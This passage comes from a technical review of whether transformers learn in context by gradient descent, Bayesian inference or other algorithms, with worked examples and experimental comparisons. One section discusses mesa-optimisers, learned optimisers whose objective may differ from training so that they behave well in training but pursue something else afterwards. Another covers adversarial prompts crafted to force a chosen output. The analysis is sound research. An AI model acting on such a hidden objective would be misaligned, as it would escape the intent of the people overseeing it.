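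If the function's weights have a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², and the labels have normal noise of variance σ², the posterior mean of the weights equals the ridge regression solution with λ = σ²/τ². With τ² = 1, the Bayesian prediction in the running example is 6 without noise, 5 with noise of variance 1, and 3 with noise of variance 5. The prediction moves toward zero because more noise gives the examples less influence relative to the prior, which is centred on zero.

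Akyürek and colleagues tested this by varying both variances. The Bayesian penalty described the transformer best at every setting. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) extends the test to mixtures of task families, where the best predictor also has to infer which family a prompt belongs to. The coefficients implied by the trained transformer's outputs followed the Bayesian mixture there too.

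The Bayesian account and gradient descent can both be right about the same network, because one describes its outputs and the other its procedure. They give the same outputs when the data have no noise, the prior treats all directions equally, and gradient descent runs from zero until it converges. Stopping gradient descent early resembles ridge regression, since both shrink the weights towards zero, but the amount of shrinkage can differ. In a direction with curvature s, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by s/(s + λ), and k gradient steps multiply it by 1 − (1 − αs)ᵏ. With λ = 5, α = 0.1 and one step, both factors are 0.5 where the curvature is 5, but where the curvature is 1, the factor is 0.17 for ridge regression and 0.10 for gradient descent.

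According to *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), earlier work proposed that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference through gradient descent, and that larger ones approximate it more closely because they can take more gradient steps. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the extra layers do more than add plain gradient steps.

The two accounts come apart when training includes only a few tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explains that ridge regression is optimal for an unlimited supply of random tasks. With a finite set of functions w₁, …, w_M, the best estimate is instead an average of those functions:

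ŵ = Σ pₘwₘ, where pₘ is proportional to exp(−(squared error of wₘ on the examples)/2σ²).

Suppose a network was trained only on y = 3x and y = −x, with noise of variance 1. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first function has a total squared error of 5 and the second has 45, so the Bayesian prediction for x = 3 is almost exactly 9. Gradient descent on the examples would approach 6, which fits the examples but is very unlikely given the training tasks. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) cites experiments in which the diversity of training tasks determined which prior the network followed.

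A Bayesian calculation can also produce a whole posterior distribution, while ordinary gradient descent on the prompt would yield only a single estimate. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to generate samples from the posterior. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from standard statistical methods. But these transformers were built and trained for this purpose, so their success doesn't imply that regression-trained transformers represent such distributions internally.

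### Prompts outside the training range

Transformers often stop matching the classical methods when prompts differ from those in training. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), networks trained on polynomials of degree 1 to 6 had almost no error on familiar prompts, but their error rose sharply when the distribution changed, while least squares still recovered the polynomial exactly. Giannou and colleagues' networks likewise stopped following the linear function when a query value fell outside the range that covered at least 99% of training values. Milder changes do less harm. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that transformers stayed closer to least squares and ridge regression than simpler networks did.

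*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites such failures as evidence that transformers memorise features of their training data instead of running an algorithm. This goes too far because an iterative algorithm with fixed constants would also fail. In the running example, Newton's iteration from M = 0.1 works because the initial error, 1 − MS, is 0.5, and each step squares it. If all the inputs were three times as large, S would be 45 and 1 − MS would be −3.5, so the error would grow with each step. The failures rule out exact least squares, but a network could still run an approximate method that works only within its training range.

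Adversarial prompts allow a more specific comparison. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered the examples in a prompt to make a network output a number they chose. They prove that changing one example is enough when the network is a linear attention layer that has learned one step of gradient descent.

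The running example shows why an attack like this can tell algorithms apart. To make one gradient step predict 100 for x = 3, an attacker can change the second example from (2, 4) to about (2, 165.7). Least squares predicts 200 on the same altered prompt, so the attack misleads both methods but produces the chosen number only for the gradient step.

Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Attacks computed for one step of gradient descent produced the target prediction in single-layer linear transformers. In GPT-2-style transformers, they increased the error but did not produce the target prediction, regardless of depth. Attacks designed against least squares led some transformers, but not others, to predictions similar to those of least squares. Attacks designed against transformers usually led least squares to predictions quite different from the transformers'. Transformers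 and least squares agreed less as the target prediction moved further from the correct answer.

These results make one gradient step or exact least squares an unlikely explanation for the deeper networks. They provide less evidence about GD++ or a limited number of Newton iterations, which weren't tested with the attacks. The poor transfer between random seeds appeared only in larger transformers, not in those with three or six layers. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only behaviour. The larger networks may run different algorithms or the same algorithm with different constants.

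### Are these models mesa-optimisers?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. They worried that a trained model that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, might have a different objective from the one used in training, and so behave well in training but pursue something else afterwards.

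Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues say that their sequence models qualify as mesa-optimisers, where the possibilities are the values of the inner model's weights and the objective is the squared error. Anwar and colleagues, who include von Oswald, also write that the single-layer result indicates mesa-optimisation.

It is hard to say whether these transformers are searching for an answer, because they may not represent their objective explicitly. In the linear attention construction, the layers change the labels but never calculate the loss or store W. Lutz and colleagues similarly argue that gradient descent works on parameters, whereas a transformer only turns data into other data. This objection isn't decisive, because training code can also update weights without using the value of the loss, and changing the labels has exactly the same effect on the predictions as changing W. Whether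 the network uses gradient descent or Newton's iteration matters little here, since both improve an estimate step by step. A network that had memorised a formula for the answer would be harder to describe as searching.

The more important objection is that these models only output a number and have no actions to choose between, so fitting a regression isn't pursuing a goal in the world. Their inner objective can still conflict with the training objective in a limited way, through ordinary statistical errors. For instance, fitting noisy labels perfectly makes predictions for new inputs worse, and an adversarial example can make the layer return an absurd answer while fitting the prompt as usual. To cause the problem Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, an objective would have to carry over from one prompt to the next and guide what the model does, but the estimate of W disappears at the end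 of each forward pass.

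## Can weight changes and prompt effects be written in the same form?

A linear layer trained by gradient descent makes the same predictions as linear attention over its training examples. Conversely, a prompt has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change of weights. Both identities are exact and hold whether or not the network has learned anything useful. Either description can replace the other, but the identities don't establish which algorithm a network runs.

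### Training as attention

For a linear layer y = Wx, a gradient step on one example changes W by eₜxₜᵀ. Here xₜ is the layer's input, and eₜ is the error signal, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. After T examples,

W = W₀ + Σ eₜxₜᵀ.

For a new input x, the brackets can move just as they do in linear attention:

Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ(xₜ · x).

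The layer's prediction is therefore the prediction of its starting weights plus a sum over its training examples. The training inputs act as keys, the error signals as values, and the new input as the query. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this "dual form" to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964 on the perceptron, an early single-layer network. They apply it to every linear layer of a deep network, where xₜ is the vector that reached the layer during training and eₜ is the error signal from backpropagation.

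In the running example, two steps of GD from W = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2 leave four pairs of inputs and error signals. The first step gives (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.4), and the second gives (1, 0.1) and (2, 0.2). For x = 3, the four pairs contribute 0.6, 2.4, 0.3 and 1.2, for a total of 4.5. The trained weight, 1.5, gives the same output, since 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer construction also predicts 4.5 from a sum of this kind, but its layers compute the errors during the forward pass, from examples in the prompt. In the dual form, the errors come from an earlier training run, and the only way to get them is to do the training.

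Under this identity, no term ever leaves the sum, so a network can forget an ability only because later terms interfere with earlier ones. Irie and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It classified one clear image of a 1 as a 3, and in the last layer the training examples with the highest total score for that image were dresses, which also had the label 3. Leaving the clothing examples out of the sums would restore the original predictions.

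They also tested whether the scores xₜ · x explain individual predictions. For a network trained only on digits, they added up the scores for each class in the last layer. The class with the highest total matched the network's answer for 84.7% of the images it classified correctly and 60.1% of those it got wrong. The scores are only a partial explanation because they leave out the error signals, which determine what each training example contributes. In a small language model, a sentence about a warship's "principal role" scored highest with passages about other warships. A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with a similar structure wasn't among the top matches.

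The dual form is too large for much practical use. The digit network's middle layer has 640,000 weights, but 3,000 training steps with 128 images each produce 384,000 pairs for that layer, or about 614 million numbers. The identity still holds with momentum and weight decay, which only change how much each term counts. Adam divides every entry of the matrix by its own factor, so its steps are no longer sums of an error times an input. The simple form of the identity therefore doesn't cover most large language models, which are usually trained with Adam.

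### From layers to whole networks

To treat a whole network f at once, we can compare gradients instead of inputs. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the output at x with respect to all the weights. A small gradient step changes the output at x by approximately

−η Σ (∂L/∂yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(x),

where yᵢ is the network's output on training example i. The dot product is called the neural tangent kernel. It counts two inputs as similar if a change of weights that affects the output at one also affects the output at the other. For y = Wx, the gradient is just x, so the kernel is the dot product of the inputs, as in the dual form.

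Jacot and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. With squared error, the network then trains like a linear model with fixed features. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states that the result holds when every hidden layer's width goes to infinity while the training time stays bounded.

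The kernel of a finite network changes as the network learns. For example, the network f(x) = uvx, with weights u and v, has gradient (vx, ux), so its kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. If training starts at u = v = 1 and ends with the network computing y = 2x, both weights grow to √2 and the kernel doubles from 2xx′ to 4xx′.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, allows for this change by adding up the tangent kernel along the whole path that the weights take during training. The total is the path kernel K, and for infinitely small steps the trained model is

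f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ),

where f₀ is the untrained model and aᵢ is an average of −∂L/∂yᵢ over the course of training. This looks like a kernel machine, a classical model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples. The theorem holds for any differentiable model, whatever its architecture.

In an ordinary kernel machine, each aᵢ is a fixed number, but here it depends on x, because the average gives more weight to the times in training when x and xᵢ had similar gradients. If the network's error on a training example was large early in training and small later, that example gets a large coefficient for new inputs that resembled it early on and a small one for inputs that came to resemble it later. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) describes it as a matter of discussion whether such models still count as kernel machines or form a broader class.

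Real training also takes steps of finite size. In the two-weight network, one step on the example (1, 2) at rate 0.1 raises u and v from 1 to 1.1, and the output from x to 1.21x. The tangent kernel at the start of the step predicts 1.2x. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes this error by following the weights in a straight line from one step to the next and averaging the gradient at the new input along that line. In the example, u and v each average 1.05 along the line, which gives exactly 1.21x. This method replaces the single kernel machine with a sum of kernel machines, one per training step, so a run of 100,000 steps needs 100,000 of them.

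These results trace a prediction back to the training examples, but the network must still be trained, because the path kernel depends on the path the weights take during training. They also don't involve attention or prompts. Dai and colleagues (2023) used the dual form in reverse to interpret attention over a prompt as a weight change, but their derivation requires linear attention, an assumption that a different identity avoids.

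### A prompt as a change of weights

In a transformer block, the context reaches a token only through the attention layer. Let z be the attention layer's output for the token without the context and z_C the output with it. The MLP then multiplies this vector by its first matrix, W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked whether some change to W could make the MLP respond to z as it would have responded to z_C. The answer is

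ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖².

The proof takes one line. Since zᵀz = ‖z‖²,

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + W(z_C − z) = Wz_C.

The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers either way, so it produces the same output. This requires only that z isn't zero. ΔW is an implicit weight update, a change of weights that would have had the same effect as the context. It has rank one, like a gradient step on one example.

For example, let

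W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]],

with z = (1, 0) and z_C = (1, 1). With the context, the MLP computes Wz_C = (3, 3). Without it, Wz is (2, 0). The difference z_C − z is (0, 1), which W turns into (1, 3), and ‖z‖² is 1. The patch is therefore

ΔW = [[1, 0], [3, 0]].

The patched matrix is [[3, 1], [3, 3]], and multiplying it by (1, 0) also gives (3, 3).

The patch doesn't account for the residual path, which adds the attention output to the MLP's result. Without the context, the block would add z instead of z_C. Dherin and colleagues correct this by adding z_C − z, here (0, 1), to the bias at the end of the MLP. The block's output then exactly matches its output with the context. The next block therefore receives the same vector for this token as it did with the context, so the same two corrections work there, and so on through the network. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the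 outputs of the blocks agreed to about 10⁻⁶.

Innocenti and Achour (2025) pointed out in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the original treatment of the residual path left the token's own vector out of the MLP's input, whereas standard transformers include it. Their version uses the same formula, with z and z_C as the full inputs to the MLP after normalisation. It also covers every token position instead of only the last.

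The model never computes any of this, because finding z_C − z takes two passes, one with the context and one without, and the model makes only the pass with the context. Dherin and colleagues state that the patched computation is equivalent to the real one but doesn't take place on the hardware.

### Why one patch isn't enough

The patch depends on the token. Suppose a second token has z = (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The context changes the MLP's result for this token from (1, 3) to (3, 3), but the first token's patch has no effect on it, since ΔW(0, 1) = (0, 0). In general, a patch computed for one token's z has no effect on vectors at right angles to that z. A model that generates a hundred tokens therefore needs a hundred sets of patches, each of which has to account for the prompt and everything generated up to that point.

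The patch is also not unique, because the equation only fixes what ΔW does to a single vector. In the example, [[1, 1], [3, 3]] also turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), as does any matrix whose first column is (1, 3). Dherin and colleagues choose the patch whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. That is a sensible convention, but nothing in the network's output favors it over the alternatives.

The proof assumes nothing about learning. It also works for a prompt that contains no task, for a network with random weights, and for a recurrent layer in place of attention. Even an untrained network therefore has a patch for every prompt, although reading the prompt doesn't make it better at anything. So the existence of a patch is not evidence that a model learns from its context, and any such evidence would have to come from what the patches contain.

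### Patches for Gemma and Falcon

Modern language models differ from the original transformer in ways that affect the derivation. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, has no bias term that could absorb the residual correction. It also normalises vectors before and after the MLP, and the MLP is gated. A gated MLP multiplies its input by two matrices and combines the results entry by entry.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the identity to such models. Both input matrices get a rank-one patch of the usual form, computed from the normalised vectors. The residual correction goes into m, the list of trainable factors by which the last normalisation multiplies its output:

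Δm = (v_C − v) / h, entry by entry,

where v_C and v are the attention outputs before normalisation, with and without the context, and h is the MLP's normalised output. A more general theorem covers Llama, Mistral and models that split the MLP into several experts. It fails if the last normalisation has no trainable factors, because the MLP's output then has a limited length and may be too short to make up for a large change in attention. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model with this design.

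They tested the patches on text generation. In one test, they prompted the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step, they ran the original model with the prompt and recorded every layer's output. They then computed patches layer by layer, ran the patched model without the prompt, and compared the two models' next tokens. When the tokens differed, they continued with the original model's token.

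Every token matched with 32-bit numbers, but only 87.5% did with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in practice. The mismatches came from dividing by h. If an entry of h is 0.001 and the residual correction there is 0.5, the factor in m has to change by 500, and a rounding error of 0.0001 in h then becomes an error of 0.05 in the output. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore put most of the correction into the MLP's last matrix and left only a small remainder for m, which restored 100% agreement. Falcon-7B, which has no normalisation after the MLP, matched on every token in both formats. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model when the context included an image.

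In theory, patching the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. In practice, patching only that layer was inaccurate, but patching the last few layers worked nearly as well as patching all of them. So even the location of the "weight change" is partly a choice.

These experiments check the arithmetic, and they show that the formulas are right for real models and that rounding errors are manageable. The researchers calculated each patch from the outputs it was supposed to reproduce, so the theorem guaranteed a match, apart from rounding. Goldwaser and colleagues themselves say that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

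### Do successive patches follow a gradient?

Dherin and colleagues do make an argument for gradient descent. Add the context one token at a time, and let zᵢ be the attention output for the query after the first i context tokens. Each new token changes the patched weights by

Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ = W₀(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)z₀ᵀ / ‖z₀‖².

They interpret this as a step of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate 1/‖z₀‖², in which the context tokens serve as training examples. If a token doesn't change the attention output, the step is zero.

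The problem is that the loss is a linear function of W with a new slope for each token, and any sequence of values can be written as gradient descent on such losses. For example, the sequence 5, 2, 9 is two steps of gradient descent at learning rate 1, the first on the loss 3w and the second on −7w. Neither loss has a minimum, and the first doesn't help to predict the second. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows algebraically from adding updates, and that the interesting part is what the steps measure. Goldwaser and colleagues are less cautious and write that the updates are more than "algebraic rearrangements", but they derive the gradient form from the same kind of loss, so the same problem applies.

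The argument is much stronger when the loss is one that someone would recognise. Dherin and colleagues show that this can happen with linear attention. They replace the MLP with one row of weights, (ω, −1), and choose attention weights similar to those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In the running example, ω starts at 0 and the query token is (3, 0). The first example, (1, 2), changes the attention output by (−0.3, −0.6), which the row of weights turns into 0.6. The patch is

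0.6 × (3, 0) / 9 = (0.2, 0),

so ω rises to 0.2. The second example contributes 2.4 and a patch of (0.8, 0), which takes ω to 1. That is exactly where one step of GD on the squared error takes W. Both patches use the errors at ω = 0, so together they make one full-batch step instead of two steps of SGD.

With several inputs, each patch contains only the part of the gradient step that affects the prediction for its own query. If the step would change the weights by (1, 1), the patch for the query (1, 0) is (1, 0), and the patch for (0, 1) is (0, 1). Dherin and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so their result proves that a transformer can carry out a gradient step, which von Oswald and colleagues had already shown.

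For softmax attention, they have an experiment instead of a proof. They trained a one-block transformer on linear functions with two inputs, then compared its implicit updates with real fine-tuning, in which SGD changed the same MLP matrix using the same examples. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions.

This is better evidence than the algebra, since the theorem doesn't require the directions to agree. But the task is very easy. Two noiseless examples usually determine a function of two inputs, so any competent method would soon make the same predictions. The researchers had also tuned the learning rate used for fine-tuning. I would like to see the same comparison on a harder problem, with Newton's method or ridge regression as an alternative to SGD.

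In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network. With attention, the updates shrank towards zero as the prompt grew longer, while with the recurrent network they stayed erratic. The researchers suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But by the formula above, an update is small whenever a new token barely changes the attention output. A layer that averages over its examples would therefore show shrinking updates as the prompt grew, whether or not it was following a gradient.

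### Reusable patches

If one patch worked for every token, the effect of a prompt would be much more like ordinary training. In general no such patch exists, but it may be possible to approximate one. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, run a model on a set of examples with and without an instruction and look for a single matrix M that comes as close as possible to all the individual patches. If zᵢ is the attention output for token i without the instruction and δᵢ is the change that the instruction makes to it, they minimise

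Σ ‖Mzᵢ − Wδᵢ‖².

This is again a least-squares problem, with the attention outputs as inputs and the required changes as labels. For the residual path, the best single correction is the average of the δᵢ. This result gives a justification for steering models by adding an average difference in activations, as many researchers already do.

For the two tokens above, the required changes are (1, 3) and (2, 0), and M = [[1, 2], [3, 0]] produces both exactly. A third token with z = (1, 1) would get the sum of the two changes, (3, 3), regardless of how the context changes it. With more tokens than dimensions, there is usually no M that fits every token exactly.

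Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The scores are percentages that measure similarity of meaning for translation and correct answers for the other tasks.

| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplying three digits | 100 | 100 |
| French word to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
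| Spanish word to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital, or the reverse | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up one of 32 new dictionary entries | 100 | 91 |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic and translation patches. These patches can therefore apply an instruction such as "multiply these numbers" to numbers that weren't in the examples, which there is no reason to expect from a patch for a single token.

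The patches are less good at storing facts. The dictionary score of 91% is for questions worded like the ones used to compute the patch. When Mazzawi and colleagues changed the wording, for instance by asking what was "stored" under a key, accuracy fell to 42.7%. With only four entries, it fell from 100% to 83.3%. The researchers attribute this to overfitting and suggest stronger regularisation. In the original model, the dictionary stays in the prompt, so attention can look up the right entry each time the question changes, whereas a fixed matrix has to produce the answer from whatever vector the new wording creates.

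## Do language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

Learning from a prompt is probably not the same as fine-tuning, which continues a language model's training on a small set of examples. The two methods lead to different predictions and generalise differently. A language model might still run gradient descent on a smaller inner model, as transformers trained on regression do, but researchers have not found one.

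### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the boldest claim. They describe in-context learning as "implicit finetuning", in which a language model computes an update to itself from the examples in its prompt. They start from the dual form and apply it in reverse. If attention has no softmax, its output for a query q is

W₀q + Σ (Vxᵢ)(Kxᵢ)ᵀq,

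where the xᵢ are the vectors of the example tokens, and V and K are the value and key matrices. W₀ stands for what attention would compute without the examples. The sum looks like a weight change with one outer product per token, and Dai and colleagues call the value vectors Vxᵢ "meta-gradients".

That name overstates the resemblance to gradient descent. In a real gradient step, the vector in that position is an error. For the example (2, 4), the error is −4 when W is 0 and −2 when W is 1, so it shrinks as the prediction improves. A value vector, by contrast, is a token's vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, and Dai and colleagues don't specify a loss whose gradient it would be. The same rearrangement also works for a transformer with random weights. Von Oswald and colleagues got a gradient step on the squared error only by choosing a value matrix that computes the error.

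The case therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in the prompt. On AGNews, where the task is to identify the topic of a news story, the three figures were 46.3%, 65.3% and 79.2%.

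These are large differences for two supposedly similar processes. Dai and colleagues instead emphasise that, averaged over the datasets, prompting also corrected 86% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. But this score leaves out the errors that only prompting corrected. On SST2, the smaller model's accuracies imply that prompting corrected at least 75% of all the zero-shot errors, whatever fine-tuning did, so its score of 92% on the errors that fine-tuning corrected is not very surprising.

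They also compared how prompting and fine-tuning change the output of each attention layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, against almost exactly zero for random changes. So the two kinds of change are similar, but only weakly.

Even this similarity is hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning was unusual. It updated only the key and value matrices, used each example once, and kept the examples in the order of the prompt. Dai and colleagues then report that prompting and fine-tuning share several properties, including using the same examples in the same order and having the same effect on attention. A post on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that they built these properties into the comparison.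 It also offers a simpler explanation for the similarity scores. Prompting and fine-tuning both improve the model at the same task, while random changes usually make it worse, so two useful changes may resemble each other regardless of how the model arrives at them.

Dai and colleagues offer further evidence based on momentum, a refinement of gradient descent that averages recent gradients. When they added a similar running average of value vectors to attention, a model with 350 million parameters averaged 54.7% instead of 51.9% over six in-context learning datasets. However, the running average also gives recent tokens more weight, which they acknowledge helps language modelling in general, so gradients aren't needed to explain the gain.

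### Models that have learned nothing

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with a better control than random vectors: a model of the same design with random weights. Such a model can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must come from the architecture or the measurement method.

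Deutch and colleagues first corrected the measurements. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before comparing the changes. Suppose the output without examples is a vector z of length 1, prompting adds a random vector of length √3 at right angles to z, and fine-tuning adds another such vector, unrelated to the first. The two changes are unrelated, but after rescaling their similarity is 0.25, because rescaling removes the same share of z from both outputs. Without the rescaling, the average similarity for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102. Deutch and colleagues also compared changes in the attention weights, whereas Dai and colleagues had compared the weights themselves.

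These are the corrected scores, averaged over five of the datasets. The middle column is for a model that kept its trained embeddings and normalisation layers but had random weights everywhere else.

| Similarity of prompting to fine-tuning | Trained model | Only embeddings and normalisation trained | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Change in attention weights | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

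Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. This is true for the attention outputs, which were Dai and colleagues' main evidence about the model's internal states, but less clear for the attention weights, where the trained model scored higher than both controls on three of the five datasets. Either way, a similarity of 0.09 is no evidence of a learned algorithm if a model with random weights also produces it.

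The scores also rely on the assumption that each attention layer changes the same way under prompting as under fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues point out that a model could run gradient descent differently, for instance in only some of its layers, and the scores might miss it.

### Information from later layers

A more basic reason to doubt that prompting imitates fine-tuning is layer causality, Deutch and colleagues' term for the restriction that a layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed. When a model reads a prompt, its third layer can't use an error that doesn't exist until the last layer. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer also depends on all the later ones.

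"In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited" proposes layer-causal gradient descent, in which a layer's update doesn't depend on later layers. A language model's last step turns the final layer's output into a prediction of the next token, and applying the same step to an earlier layer's output often gives a reasonable prediction too. Layer-causal gradient descent makes a prediction this way at every layer, computes its loss, and uses that loss to update only that layer, one token at a time.

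Over six datasets, the average similarity to prompting rose modestly, from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. AGNews was an exception on both measures. Deutch and colleagues caution that the layer-causal method makes much larger updates, which might affect the scores by themselves, and that they didn't tune its learning rate. The updates from the two kinds of gradient descent had little in common, with similarities of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets.

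None of this counts against the results for regression-trained transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues use "gradient descent" to mean descent on a linear model, whose gradient has a simple formula that each layer can compute from its input. Dai and colleagues use the term for a quite different computation, which involves the gradient of the whole language model with respect to its own weights.

### Some weights or all weights

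Shen and colleagues also distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some weights make a transformer's in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The constructions by von Oswald and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues support this claim. The stronger claim, which Shen and colleagues test directly, is that the equivalence holds for any well-defined task and any weights that come from pretraining on text. The constructions don't establish this.

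They admit that such a universal claim may be too strong, and say they made it universal because they didn't know which restrictions would be reasonable. A single model and task on which the two processes differ would refute the claim, but a language model could still use gradient descent on some other tasks.

Shen and colleagues' first argument concerns sparsity, the share of a matrix's entries that are zero. If the input and the label each have 4,096 numbers, von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would each have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of their entries would be zero. In the value matrix, about 75% would be zero. Shen and colleagues counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and they found far fewer.

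This is a weak argument. The construction depends only on products of matrices, so many other key and query matrices, including ones with no zeros, perform the same gradient step. There is also no reason to expect a real model to store the input in one half of its vector and the label in the other. If it mixes them, the matrices that read them will be dense.

A similar problem affects their observation about GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining, its weights kept changing while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same. Shen and colleagues infer that in-context learning doesn't depend on one special setting of the weights. That is surely true, but the weights can change a lot without changing the algorithm the model runs.

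### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues' next argument, which is better, is that if prompting is equivalent to some learning algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Reordering the examples in a prompt affects the model's output, but it makes no difference to full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all the examples.

To measure this, they prompted LLaMA-7B with eight AGNews examples in ten random orders and recorded how much its output probabilities varied. They did the same for fine-tuning with GD, SGD and Adam. The probabilities varied much more under prompting than under any of the three optimizers. GPT-J and Qwen-7B gave similar results.

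Deutch and colleagues reply that the order of the examples matters if gradient descent processes them one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiment. For example, no line through the origin exactly fits the points (1, 2) and (2, 2). At a learning rate of 0.2, SGD moves the slope W from 0 to 0.88 if it processes the points in this order, and to 1.04 in reverse order. One full-batch step gives 0.6 in either order.

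Shen and colleagues included SGD in their comparison and found it less sensitive to the order of examples than prompting. But they trained for 200 passes through the examples, measured sensitivity every 20 passes, and found that it falls as training continues. A language model reads its prompt once, so the natural comparison is with a single pass of SGD. Order may matter more after one pass, but they did not measure it at that point.

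Even von Oswald and colleagues' construction can depend on the order of the examples if it has a causal mask and more than one layer. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but only weak evidence against the approximate, one-pass methods that a language model could plausibly run.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same examples

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's predictions when it had examples in its prompt with its predictions after fine-tuning on the same examples with GD. They used one, two, four or eight examples from AGNews, SST-2 (the same sentiment dataset), and CB and RTE, two datasets about whether one statement follows from another. They fine-tuned for 200 passes at four learning rates. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most likely next tokens the two methods had in common, and how well the probabilities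 of those shared tokens agreed.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the results less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. The gap was about the same for models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With a single example, at least one fine-tuning setting reached accuracy similar to prompting on each dataset, but the setting varied by dataset, and the output probabilities still differed from those of prompting.

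Fine-tuning on eight examples worked badly, and Shen and colleagues blame overfitting. More examples helped a lot:

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | After fine-tuning on 512 examples | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% | 26 |
| CB | 39% | 72% | 33 |
| AGNews | 42% | 69% | 27 |
| RTE | 36% | 65% | 29 |

According to Shen and colleagues, fine-tuning on 512 examples performs about as well as prompting with a few. An answer counts as correct only if it is the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, so guessing would score close to zero. They couldn't test a prompt with 512 examples because it wouldn't fit in LLaMA's input. It isn't clear where the 512 examples for CB came from, since Deutch and colleagues list only 250 training examples for it.

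This is strong evidence that prompting doesn't do what fine-tuning the whole model does. The disagreement between output probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates or numbers of passes also had few top tokens in common.

The experiment provides less evidence about a smaller inner model. Shen and colleagues tested for one by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, from either the middle or the end of the network, and found similar gaps. They acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possible sub-models. Their test also changed a real value matrix using the usual language-modelling loss, whereas in-context gradient descent wouldn't change any of the transformer's own weights. The fine-tuned model's failure to match prompting therefore doesn't rule out in-context gradient descent.

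### Induction heads

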